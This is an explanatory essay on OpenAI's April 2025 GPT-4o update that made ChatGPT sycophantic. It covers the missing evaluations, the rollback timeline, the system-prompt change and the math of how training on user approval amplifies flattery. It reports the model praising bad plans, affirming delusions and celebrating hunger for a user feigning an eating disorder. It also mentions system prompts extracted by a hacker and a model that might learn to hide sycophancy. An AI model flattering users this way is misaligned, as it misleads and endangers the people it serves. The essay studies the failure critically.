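Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and the Times reports that some AI experts were astounded to learn that OpenAI didn't already have one. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that it had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and that its research on mirroring and emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. According to the Times, work on sycophancy tests was already under way. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went slightly further than the company had, summarizing the post-mortem as an admission that it "ran no evals for sycophancy".

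OpenAI also had a written standard to test against. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February, ten weeks before the launch, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" with three examples, each pairing a user's message with an acceptable answer and unacceptable ones. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku. Both sample answers praise it warmly, but only the acceptable one suggests an improvement and notes that the poem departs from the traditional syllable pattern.

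The examples also show how hard it is to define sycophancy. In another, a user shares a definition of the US electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". The Model Spec labels it sycophantic to call the definition great, even though that contradicts the user, so a test that counted only agreement would miss this case. The third example is about which president the model prefers. None of the three involves illness, delusion or a dangerous plan, so a test made from them would have covered flattery over small things.

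On the day it published that version, OpenAI announced that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test whether models followed each principle in the document. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that the company had produced the prompts with AI models and expert reviewers, and that it was releasing them to the public. If the prompts covered every principle, including the one on sycophancy, then OpenAI seems to have had at least some relevant prompts before the launch, but it had not made a sycophancy test part of its decision to release a model.

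A small number of prompts might not have been enough. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the 2025 prompts as a first set and present the first full version, which has 596 prompts for 225 requirements, or between two and three per requirement on average. They call this a "low-resolution view" of how well a model follows the rules. A suite with so few prompts per requirement could easily miss a change in how a model responds to one kind of person.

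Their method shows how a company can test behaviour that has no answer key. Each prompt comes with a short description of what would count as following the rule. An AI grader scores the model's answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To check the descriptions, researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them as acceptable or not, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. People outside the company have made similar tests. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to check 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against their developers' published rules, and found consistent discrepancies.

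A rough test takes much less time to build. VentureBeat reported within days of the launch that a developer, Tim Duffy, had published a sycophancy benchmark called syco-bench. It's unclear whether his test or Anthropic's would have caught HH. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler argues that OpenAI should have had sycophancy tests, but he also questions what they would have shown.

OpenAI could still have tested HH for sycophancy without deciding exactly how much praise is right. It could have shown HH and the existing version the same weak business plans and alarming personal decisions, and had graders compare the answers. This would have measured only how much HH differed from a model that was already somewhat sycophantic, but the problem the testers seem to have noticed was an increase. OpenAI had the staff, written rules and earlier model it needed for the comparison.

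### How fair it is to call the update lightly tested

OpenAI ran many checks on the update. Lambert calls the process "fairly extensive" and estimates that it produced hundreds of separate signals, nearly all favourable. He finds it impressive, in some ways, that such failures are not more common. The update was therefore not lightly tested overall, though its behaviour may have been. OpenAI admits that its offline evaluations were not "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy, and outsiders cannot judge how thorough the A/B test was without knowing its size and length.

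OpenAI's mistake was closer to testing for the wrong things than to testing too little. More mathematics problems or a larger A/B test would still have favored the model. Lambert argues that OpenAI had made its training more complicated without expanding its evaluations to match. In this update, it added a reward signal based on user ratings, then relied partly on user ratings to judge the result. Anything that inflated the ratings in training could also inflate them in the test.

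But the phrase leaves out the vibe check, which did test for roughly the right thing and produced a warning. OpenAI's process failed first because the formal tests didn't measure the fault, and again when the company discounted the people who had noticed something because those tests showed no problem.

A sycophancy test would fix only part of this. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI tests for particular problems it has already thought of, and not for worrying behaviour in general. He wants the company to brainstorm what else might soon go wrong and to write a test for every rule in the Model Spec. Hullman asks whether developers can ever finish a list of such tests, since each new kind of feedback in training may create faults anywhere in a model's behaviour. If they can't, they will always depend partly on people who notice that a model seems wrong before anyone can say why. Adler warned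 in Goldman (2025), *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that a company that trains a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious.

### What OpenAI promised

The post-mortem contains most of the changes that OpenAI promised. The last item below comes from OpenAI's first statement, of 29 April.

1. Approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block it. This applies even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.
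2. Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process.
3. Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision, before any users receive the model.
4. In some cases, run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
5. Improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests.
6. Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
7. Announce updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, and explain their known limitations.
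8. Make people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a larger part of its safety work.
9. Change how it collects and uses feedback, so that long-term user satisfaction counts heavily.

Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Release notes and an alpha phase are public by nature, but outsiders can see the results of a sycophancy evaluation only if OpenAI publishes them. The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to verify, because a model OpenAI decides not to release normally leaves no public trace. Mowshowitz read that promise as a form of the veto he wanted, but OpenAI set no threshold for blocking a launch and did not say who would decide.

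The company also left out two changes that would have addressed the April failure directly. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and Mowshowitz criticised this omission. It also did not promise to release updates to ChatGPT's users more slowly, although the April version had reached all of them in two days.

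## How the fault was found and what the rollback restored

OpenAI took about five days to release the April update, recognise the problem and restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's post-mortem, and several others come from a single article that The Decoder updated as the story developed.

### The timeline

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
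| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Altman announces it on X |
| Saturday 26 April | Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much" is already in the press |
| Sunday 27 April | Complaints spread on social media; late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins the full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the older version by morning, and paying users follow during the day |

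OpenAI published the days but not the hours, so these intervals are approximate. The first mitigation came about three and a half days after midday on Thursday, and the full reversal came about five days after. If we count from midday on Friday, when everyone had the update, the first mitigation took about two and a half days and the full reversal about four.

The rollback took about 24 hours, a pace OpenAI chose to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI spent the longest stretch, from Friday to late Sunday, watching how people used the model and deciding what to do, so an earlier decision would have saved more time than a faster rollback.

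OpenAI wrote that the problem was clear by Sunday, but Altman had acknowledged the flattery and promised a fix at least a day earlier. He seems to have treated it at first as a tuning problem. On Monday The Decoder was still reporting that he planned some short-term fixes that day and more during the week, and that he also saw good points in the recent updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had decided by Sunday to withdraw HH. Altman may have written before that decision, or preferred not to announce it until the rollback was under way.

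### Who noticed

OpenAI's account of the weekend is vague about what revealed the fault. The company wrote that it spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". The feedback could have been thumbs-down ratings, messages to the company or angry posts on X. In its first statement, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this", which suggests public complaints mattered.

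Hill and Valentino-DeVries mostly credit OpenAI's "most vocal users", who complained right away. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) also dates the first complaints to that weekend. It reproduces an X post of 27 April in which a user asked when OpenAI would withdraw the new GPT-4o and called it the "most misaligned model released to date by anyone".

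OpenAI probably did not notice the fault from its usual metrics. In the A/B test, people had liked HH's answers and returned to it more often, and other users had no obvious reason to behave differently a few days later. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It therefore had no routine way to find the most dangerous answers.

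OpenAI probably detected the fault mainly through public complaints, though only its own data from that weekend could confirm this. Neither account describes an internal measurement that revealed the fault, and Altman's early admission is consistent with the company reading users' posts. Some staff already had reason to suspect HH because expert testers had doubted it before launch, so the complaints may have persuaded OpenAI of something that part of the company already believed.

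The people who complained were not typical users. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in *The dangers of sycophancy* that lots of people seemed to like the sycophancy. According to VentureBeat, Jang, the head of Model Behavior, acknowledged that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it inspiring for brainstorming and design. Others found it off-putting.

Even a specialist could take a while to object to the flattery. Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline and received increasingly extravagant praise, including "a game-changer". She admitted that she enjoyed it until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

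Many of the best-known examples came from people who were testing the model. The cereal cafe was a joke, and the narrator who heard radio signals was invented. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another user who feigned an eating disorder and received affirmations that celebrated hunger. These users recognised a bad answer because they already knew what a good one looked like. Someone who sincerely believed in a bad plan or a delusion would have taken the same answer as confirmation and had no reason to report it.

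Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, wrote that when the update arrived, he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as usual (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). He called this impression purely anecdotal. Unlike complaints, however, the theories came from people who were presumably delighted with what ChatGPT had told them. A company could look for similar changes in what people do after using its model, without waiting for anyone to dislike the answers.

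Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, thought people were talking about the fault because it was so crude. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he wrote that GPT-4o had been "really, really bad at being a sycophant" and predicted that AI would soon flatter people more skilfully. Georgetown Law repeats the warning in its brief.

If Stewart is right, the few days OpenAI needed show only how long it takes to catch a model that calls an obvious joke genius. A subtler model might offer two sensible criticisms of a bad business plan and then endorse it anyway. Its users would have less to screenshot, and some would trust the endorsement more because of the criticisms.

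Relying on complaints could also make sycophancy harder to detect over time. If a company removes only the flattery people object to, complaints will drop even though the flattery they enjoy remains. If the company takes that drop as proof of success, it will have no reason to look for the rest.

### The change to the system prompt

OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours because it is text that engineers can replace without training a model or deploying a different one.

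OpenAI did not publish either version of the system prompt, but Willison (2025) reports in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had captured both. OpenAI replaced the old instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe" with one to engage "warmly yet honestly" and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It also asked the model for directness, professionalism and "grounded honesty".

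Comparing the two versions of the prompt made the old wording look like the cause, and Willison at first described it that way. He later added a correction, after OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not to blame and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. An unchanged instruction cannot by itself explain a sudden change in behaviour, although a new model might follow it more strongly than its predecessor did.

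The correction casts doubt on McLaughlin's explanation. That Monday he had blamed the system message and written that the company had "found an antidote". He may have meant some other part of the prompt or been passing on an early diagnosis. In its post-mortem that Friday, OpenAI attributed the fault to training and described the prompt change as a way to mitigate "much of the negative impact quickly".

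The new prompt treated only a symptom because it left the trained model unchanged. To follow it, the model had to distinguish ungrounded praise from deserved praise, and training had distorted that judgement. Jang told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt a tool to control something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, and that OpenAI was relying more on changes in training.

OpenAI published no measurements of how well the new prompt worked, and the other evidence is thin. The radio-signals reply probably came from HH after the prompt changed, which suggests that the new prompt did not prevent some of the worst answers, though The Verge got a milder reply to the same text. The change made sense as a stopgap because it took little work and some users would otherwise have had an unmodified HH for up to two more days.

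OpenAI seems to have kept the new wording after the emergency. A leaked prompt on GitHub, *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025), dates from a week after the rollback and still begins its instructions with "Engage warmly yet honestly". The leak is probably genuine, because the wording matches what Pliny had already published. Some caution is still needed, since a model can make up instructions when a user demands them. The person who posted this prompt had to ask several times, and labelled one of ChatGPT's earlier answers "simulated instructions".

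The rollback therefore gave users an older model with newer instructions, which was not exactly what they had before 24 April. Anyone comparing ChatGPT in early April with ChatGPT in May would also have been comparing two sets of instructions, and could not be sure how the older model would have behaved without the new wording.

### Which version came back

OpenAI never publicly named the version it restored, calling it "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" and later "the previous GPT‑4o version". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version released in late March, known internally as GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but gives no source.

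OpenAI's release notes support the Times. In the 29 April entry, the company wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o", meaning the 25 April update. The GPT-4o update before that is dated 27 March. To return to November's version, OpenAI would also have had to undo the March update and another from 29 January, and "the previous version" would have been an odd name for the result.

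The leaked prompt of 6 May gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024. OpenAI stated in January 2025 that it had extended GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, so the cutoff fits a version from that January or later but not the November version. This isn't proof, because the cutoff is only text that OpenAI writes into the prompt, but the company had no apparent reason to get it wrong.

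The November date may come from how OpenAI labels models for developers, since only some versions get a permanent, dated name. In March OpenAI said it planned to turn the new GPT-4o into a dated model within weeks. A contributor to the developer forum thread *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?* thought this had never happened. If so, a journalist who looked up the last dated GPT-4o before April would have found the November version. This explanation of the mistake is a guess, but the Times's identification is much better supported than the November one.

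eWeek added to the confusion by reporting that the problem seemed to stem from the update of 27 March. OpenAI had withdrawn April's update, so eWeek probably mixed up the two, which is easy to do when both have the same name and OpenAI advertised both as making GPT-4o feel "more intuitive". But if the March update did contribute to the sycophancy, then OpenAI had put part of the problem back.

There is good evidence that GG, the version the rollback restored, was also sycophantic. Altman complained of sycophancy in "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the versions he meant. When The Decoder first reported that he had conceded ChatGPT flattered too much, it wrote that the updated model "still" did so, as though the habit were familiar.

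According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The release notes describe a model that wrote cleaner code and more reliable programs, and followed complicated instructions better. Returning to January's version would have taken these benefits away from many people.

It's also unclear whether an older version would have been much better. Mowshowitz, commenting on a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, wrote that the April update "made things way worse but the pattern isn't new". OpenAI has not published sycophancy scores for January's version, GG and HH, which would show how much each update added. When it made the decision, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it may not have known how much sycophancy it was accepting in exchange for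 better code.

OpenAI's phrase "more balanced" is accurate if it means more balanced than HH. But the company chose to restore a version that its own chief executive had just criticised, which limited how much the rollback could fix.

### Whether ChatGPT was fixed

After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart made a quick check by asking ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but added that there was no evidence that any human is literally divine. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered more bluntly, "Nah, you're not a god".

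Stewart's test shows that the restored version could reject an absurd suggestion, but one question is a poor test of the behaviour that had worried people. Georgetown Law cites a user who said that, after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o had begun insisting that the user was a divine messenger. A model might pass Stewart's test and still gradually give in to a user over a long conversation.

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities. His team checked, for example, whether ChatGPT could trick people into accepting insecure computer code or persuade them to vote a certain way. On 8 May he turned to testing ChatGPT for sycophancy, asking whether it was "actually fixed now". He feared that preventing AI misbehaviour might be far harder than the world could currently manage.

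By then, ChatGPT's users no longer had access to HH. Outsiders could still measure how sycophantic the restored version was, but they could not run the same prompts on HH to see how much the rollback had helped. Only OpenAI could easily make that comparison, and it had a strong interest in the result.

Nearly three months later, on 30 July, Georgetown Law noted in a brief that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The brief lists open questions, including what tests OpenAI had used to confirm that its corrections worked and how it had told people that some of the answers they received in April raised safety concerns.

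The brief says there is some evidence that sycophancy persisted after the rollback, but it supports this only by noting that the whole industry had the problem before and after April and that experts expected subtler forms. Neither point is based on measurements of the restored GPT-4o. The Times's reporting on the following months is stronger evidence because it covers what ChatGPT told particular people.

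### Days for one fault, months for another

OpenAI had received a warning about the milder problem before it released HH. In March, Altman and other leaders got a flood of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had alerted the company to the "new behaviour".

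The behaviour may have begun before GG. OpenAI released GG on 27 March, so unless all the emails came in the last days of the month, some of the writers had been using an earlier version. The Times also attributes the change in ChatGPT to a series of updates that year. Returning to the version before GG might therefore have reduced the problem without removing it.

The emails and the April complaints both reached the top of the company, but only the complaints led to quick action. People who complained about HH said exactly what was wrong and attached screenshots that anyone could understand. The emails came from happy customers, so to see a fault in them, someone at OpenAI had to suspect that an unusually enthusiastic user might be in trouble, then look at similar conversations to find out how common they were. Staff also had to pick these emails out of the other strange mail that the head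 of a famous AI company presumably receives.

The few alarming emails gave OpenAI a reason to find out how many of its 500 million weekly users were affected, though it could not have worked that out from the emails alone. Searching even a modest sample of conversations might have shown whether ChatGPT was encouraging grandiose beliefs. OpenAI was not yet looking for such things, and a month after the emails it released a worse version.

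OpenAI began to correct HH within three and a half days of starting its release. The milder problem lasted until August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model and proved less validating. That was about five months after the emails and more than three months after the rollback.

A mild fault can do more harm than a severe one if it lasts longer. HH was available to everyone for about four days, whereas GG, or something close to it, was the default for roughly four months, or 30 times as long. If GG did only a tenth as much harm per day as HH, it would still have done three times as much in total. The tenth is an invented figure, and nobody has published a real one. But we can infer little about the total harm from the speed of the rollback unless we also know how much sycophancy remained afterwards.

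The withdrawal of HH did help OpenAI to recognise the milder problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it made the company speed up its work on sycophancy tests, and that OpenAI began to "put the puzzle pieces together" from the April episode, its study with MIT and reports of troubling conversations. Here OpenAI learned from deployment much as one would expect from its doctrine. But it learned about the subtle fault partly because a later update had exaggerated it, and a company cannot count on its next update to make a hidden fault obvious.

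## Why training on user approval produces flattery

OpenAI traced the April fault to a change in training. It had started rewarding GPT-4o for answers that users liked, and users often like answers that agree with them. Theory and experiments from other organisations make this explanation plausible, but OpenAI has not published the data that would confirm it.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it blamed the update's changes, including the new reward for thumbs ratings, which it believed had together weakened the primary reward signal.

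OpenAI hedged nearly every part of this explanation. It said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it called the whole account an "early assessment". It did not reveal how much weight it gave each signal or report results from training the same model without the new signal. That comparison would be the most direct test of the diagnosis, and only OpenAI can run it.

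It is also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something the company normally uses to teach its models, while the second describes an "additional" signal. OpenAI may have used ratings in a weaker form before April, which would fit the evidence that earlier versions of GPT-4o also flattered people.

Lambert inferred from the post-mortem that OpenAI had trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up. He suspected this reward model was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever of several rewards is easiest to increase. He also wondered who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button. People click thumbs-down in frustration, but he thought a thumbs-up might often reward answers that merely invite more engagement.

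Users who rate answers may be a small minority. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's users gave a "Love" reaction to about one chatbot message in a thousand. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If its rate is similar, a few users' tastes helped shape the model that everyone else received.

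### How a reward changes a model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when a reward makes a model more sycophantic. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people's judgements supply the reward. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In the simplest case, every answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

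The theory assumes that training looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The starting model is the model as it enters this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The larger the optimization strength, β, the further the model moves from its starting point to increase reward.

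This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here e is about 2.718, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. On this account, training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, making some more common and others rarer.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the resulting change in any behaviour:

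change in the behaviour = covariance of the behaviour with e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, in this case agreement with a false belief and reward, across the starting model's answers. If answers that agree with the false belief tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is positive. Training then increases sycophancy, whether or not anyone intends it to, and it likewise reduces sycophancy if the high rewards go to corrections.

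When answers fall into just two groups, Corollary 2 turns this into a formula that one can work out by hand:

change in the agreement rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

The starting model agrees with the false belief in a share p of its answers. The term m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among the correcting ones. Sycophancy goes up if m₁ is greater than m₀ and down if it is smaller.

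The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, and it is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind. A biased reward should therefore change a model's answers about simple arithmetic very little, and have much more effect on questions where the model often gives both kinds of answer. This may partly explain why the best-known answers from April were praise and encouragement rather than false statements of fact.

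Strong training can also have a different effect from weak training on the same reward. With a small β, only the average rewards of the two groups matter. With a large β, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case where the change reverses direction. A company that tests a new reward in a short, weak training run can't assume that the full run will change the model in the same direction.

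### A worked example: three small changes

This example uses invented numbers to show how changes that each look safe can add up to a bad model. Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 30 per cent of the time. The primary reward gives 1 to an answer that corrects the user and 0 to one that agrees. The user reward does the reverse. The primary reward has weight w, the user reward has weight 1 − w, and the optimization strength β is 2.

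A correcting answer then earns a total reward of w, and an agreeing answer earns 1 − w. By the formula above, the trained model's agreement rate is

0.3 × e^(2(1 − w)) ÷ [0.3 × e^(2(1 − w)) + 0.7 × e^(2w)]

At first the company gives the primary reward a weight of 0.80. After training, the model agrees with the false belief in about 11 per cent of its answers, which is (0.3 × 1.49) / (0.3 × 1.49 + 0.7 × 4.95), or 0.45 / 3.91. The rate was 30 per cent before training, so the primary reward has cut sycophancy by more than half.

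Now three teams each propose a change that would lower the weight by 0.12.

| Changes included | Weight of the primary reward | Agreement with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 11.4% |
| One | 0.68 | 17.3% |
| Two | 0.56 | 25.2% |
| Three | 0.44 | 35.3% |

Suppose the company's rule is that training must not leave a model more sycophantic than it was at the start, when it agreed 30 per cent of the time. Each of the three changes passes by itself, with the model agreeing 17 per cent of the time, but together they raise the rate to 35 per cent and fail. This happens because once the primary reward's weight drops below 0.5, the user reward outweighs it, and training begins to encourage sycophancy instead of suppressing it.

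Each of the three changes multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.6, and the changes don't otherwise interact. Testing them one at a time misses the problem because no single change exceeds the margin of safety on its own. OpenAI's description of changes that "had looked beneficial individually" is consistent with this, although its changes may also have interacted in more complicated ways.

The company could also weaken the primary reward's influence without lowering its weight. Only the gap between the two totals matters, so adding 0.24 to the user reward and leaving the primary reward at 0.80 would have the same effect as the first change in the table.

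The example favours OpenAI by assuming that someone was measuring agreement. The company had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it could not have seen a rise from 11 to 17 per cent when it tested each change separately.

### Why raters might favour agreement

In the example, the user reward favours agreement by assumption. In practice, a reward model learns what to favour from people's ratings, which are usually comparisons between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning such comparisons into scores, the difference between two answers' rewards determines the odds that a person prefers one to the other.

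Shapira and colleagues show what kind of bias in the ratings leads a reward model to favor agreement. They consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. A reward model that fits the ratings perfectly gives agreeing answers a higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

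Training can turn a mild bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that doesn't, and choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. With an optimization strength of 2, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 squared, or 2.25. A model that began by agreeing 30 per cent of the time would end at 49 per cent. With a strength of 4, it would end at 68 per cent, even though the raters' preference had not changed.

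For training on user approval to produce flattery, raters must prefer agreement on average, not just most of the time. If they mildly like most agreeing answers but intensely dislike a few, those few can pull the average below zero. The harmful bias is towards agreeing with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. If raters rewarded agreement with people on both sides, the reward model would learn that agreement itself is good.

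This part of the theory covers comparisons between pairs of answers, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer. But Theorem 1 holds wherever the reward comes from, so if OpenAI's thumbs signal favoured agreeable answers, as the company believes it sometimes did, training on it would produce the same amplification.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it, while an independent rater may not hold the belief. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted by Lambert that sycophancy "probably results" from having the same person do both. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Neither the conjecture nor Schulman's remark is an experimental result.

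*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, provides the best evidence on actual ratings. The researchers used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three public human preference datasets, then compared the answers people chose with those they rejected.

People slightly favoured the more agreeable answer. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the answer people chose was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable.

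Much of this preference was also reasonable, since it was often largest where the user was right and the model should agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. They add that a collection full of correct claims could still teach a model a broad link between agreement and reward, which it might then apply to false claims.

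The collections differed most when users made false claims about moral or personal matters. The gap in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so raters there slightly preferred answers that pushed back. Chatbot Arena's result fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, since its voters are real users who do this. But the collections also differ in their questions and in the instructions raters received, which could explain the contrast.

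The study shows that how much approval favours flattery depends heavily on who gives it and what they are judging. OpenAI was collecting approval from ordinary users, some of whom were asking about their own lives. The Chatbot Arena figures suggest the bias may be strongest in those conversations. However, none of the three collections contains ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, and the study did not train models on the preferences it measured.

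### What happened when researchers measured real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether existing reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three publicly available reward models.

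Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, even though the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so training on these rewards would make a model less sycophantic about some mistakes and more sycophantic about others.

The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A related model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

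The researchers acknowledge that the reward models might have liked the style of the agreeing answers instead of the agreement. They produced those answers by instructing a model to support the user, which may also have made the answers sound warmer or more confident. The experiment also covers only factual questions and fairly small public reward models, so its percentages are weak evidence of how ChatGPT's training rewarded answers about a bad business plan.

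### Why the A/B test could not catch it

In its A/B test, OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them more, which then raises its ratings in the A/B test.

In the worked example, the user reward is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, so the average user rating on those prompts equals the agreement rate. As sycophancy rises from 11 to 35 per cent, so does user approval. Anyone who judged the three changes by approval alone would conclude that they had tripled the model's quality.

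More generally, the same mathematics implies that if a company puts more weight on one reward and changes nothing else, the average of that reward cannot fall, because a quantity's covariance with itself is never negative. The company should therefore expect a good score on the trained signal whether the model has become more useful or merely more pleasing.

Han and colleagues saw this happen with real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict Love reactions, then used it to train three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward had. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

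| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained version clearly scored highest on the measure that resembles OpenAI's, but it scored lowest of the three for helpfulness on a separate reward model trained on expert ratings. Its tone had become more cheerful, and it had started ending conversations unnecessarily, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

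Han and colleagues found that the Love reward sometimes penalised answers that rightly refused a request, since users rarely reward a refusal. User approval could likewise penalise a model for resisting a dangerous plan and reward it for supporting one. But the experiment did not measure sycophancy, so it does not show that training on approval made Meta's chatbot endorse bad ideas.

A reward model only predicts what users will like, and OpenAI's A/B test checked whether they really did. The test could have exposed a model that earned high scores while annoying people. But the checks overlap heavily. In Meta's data from ten earlier versions of its chatbot, none of which it had trained directly for Love reactions, the reward model's scores on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live reactions. A company with such a reward model could predict most of what the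 test would show about approval, and would learn little about anything else from the test.

HH also did well on the other measure, return visits, but this was not a fully independent check either. At Meta, new users whose share of thumbs-up ratings was ten percentage points higher had 5 per cent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, but if people come back to a chatbot they like, ratings and return visits will often reward the same behaviour.

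Users can also give higher ratings to worse advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an A/B test like OpenAI's, the sycophantic model would have scored higher.

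A model can become more accurate without gaining much human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment that trained a model on a perfect reward, based on whether its answers were correct. Correctness rose, but approval increased only slightly or fell. On reading-based questions, the explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators said they were unsure. With an imperfect reward, approval and the share of wrong answers that people accepted both rose much more.

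OpenAI could have learned more from the same trial by having people with no stake in the conversations judge a sample of the answers, or by having graders check the answers against the Model Spec. Either would have added information that the training had not already used.

### How training can single out susceptible users

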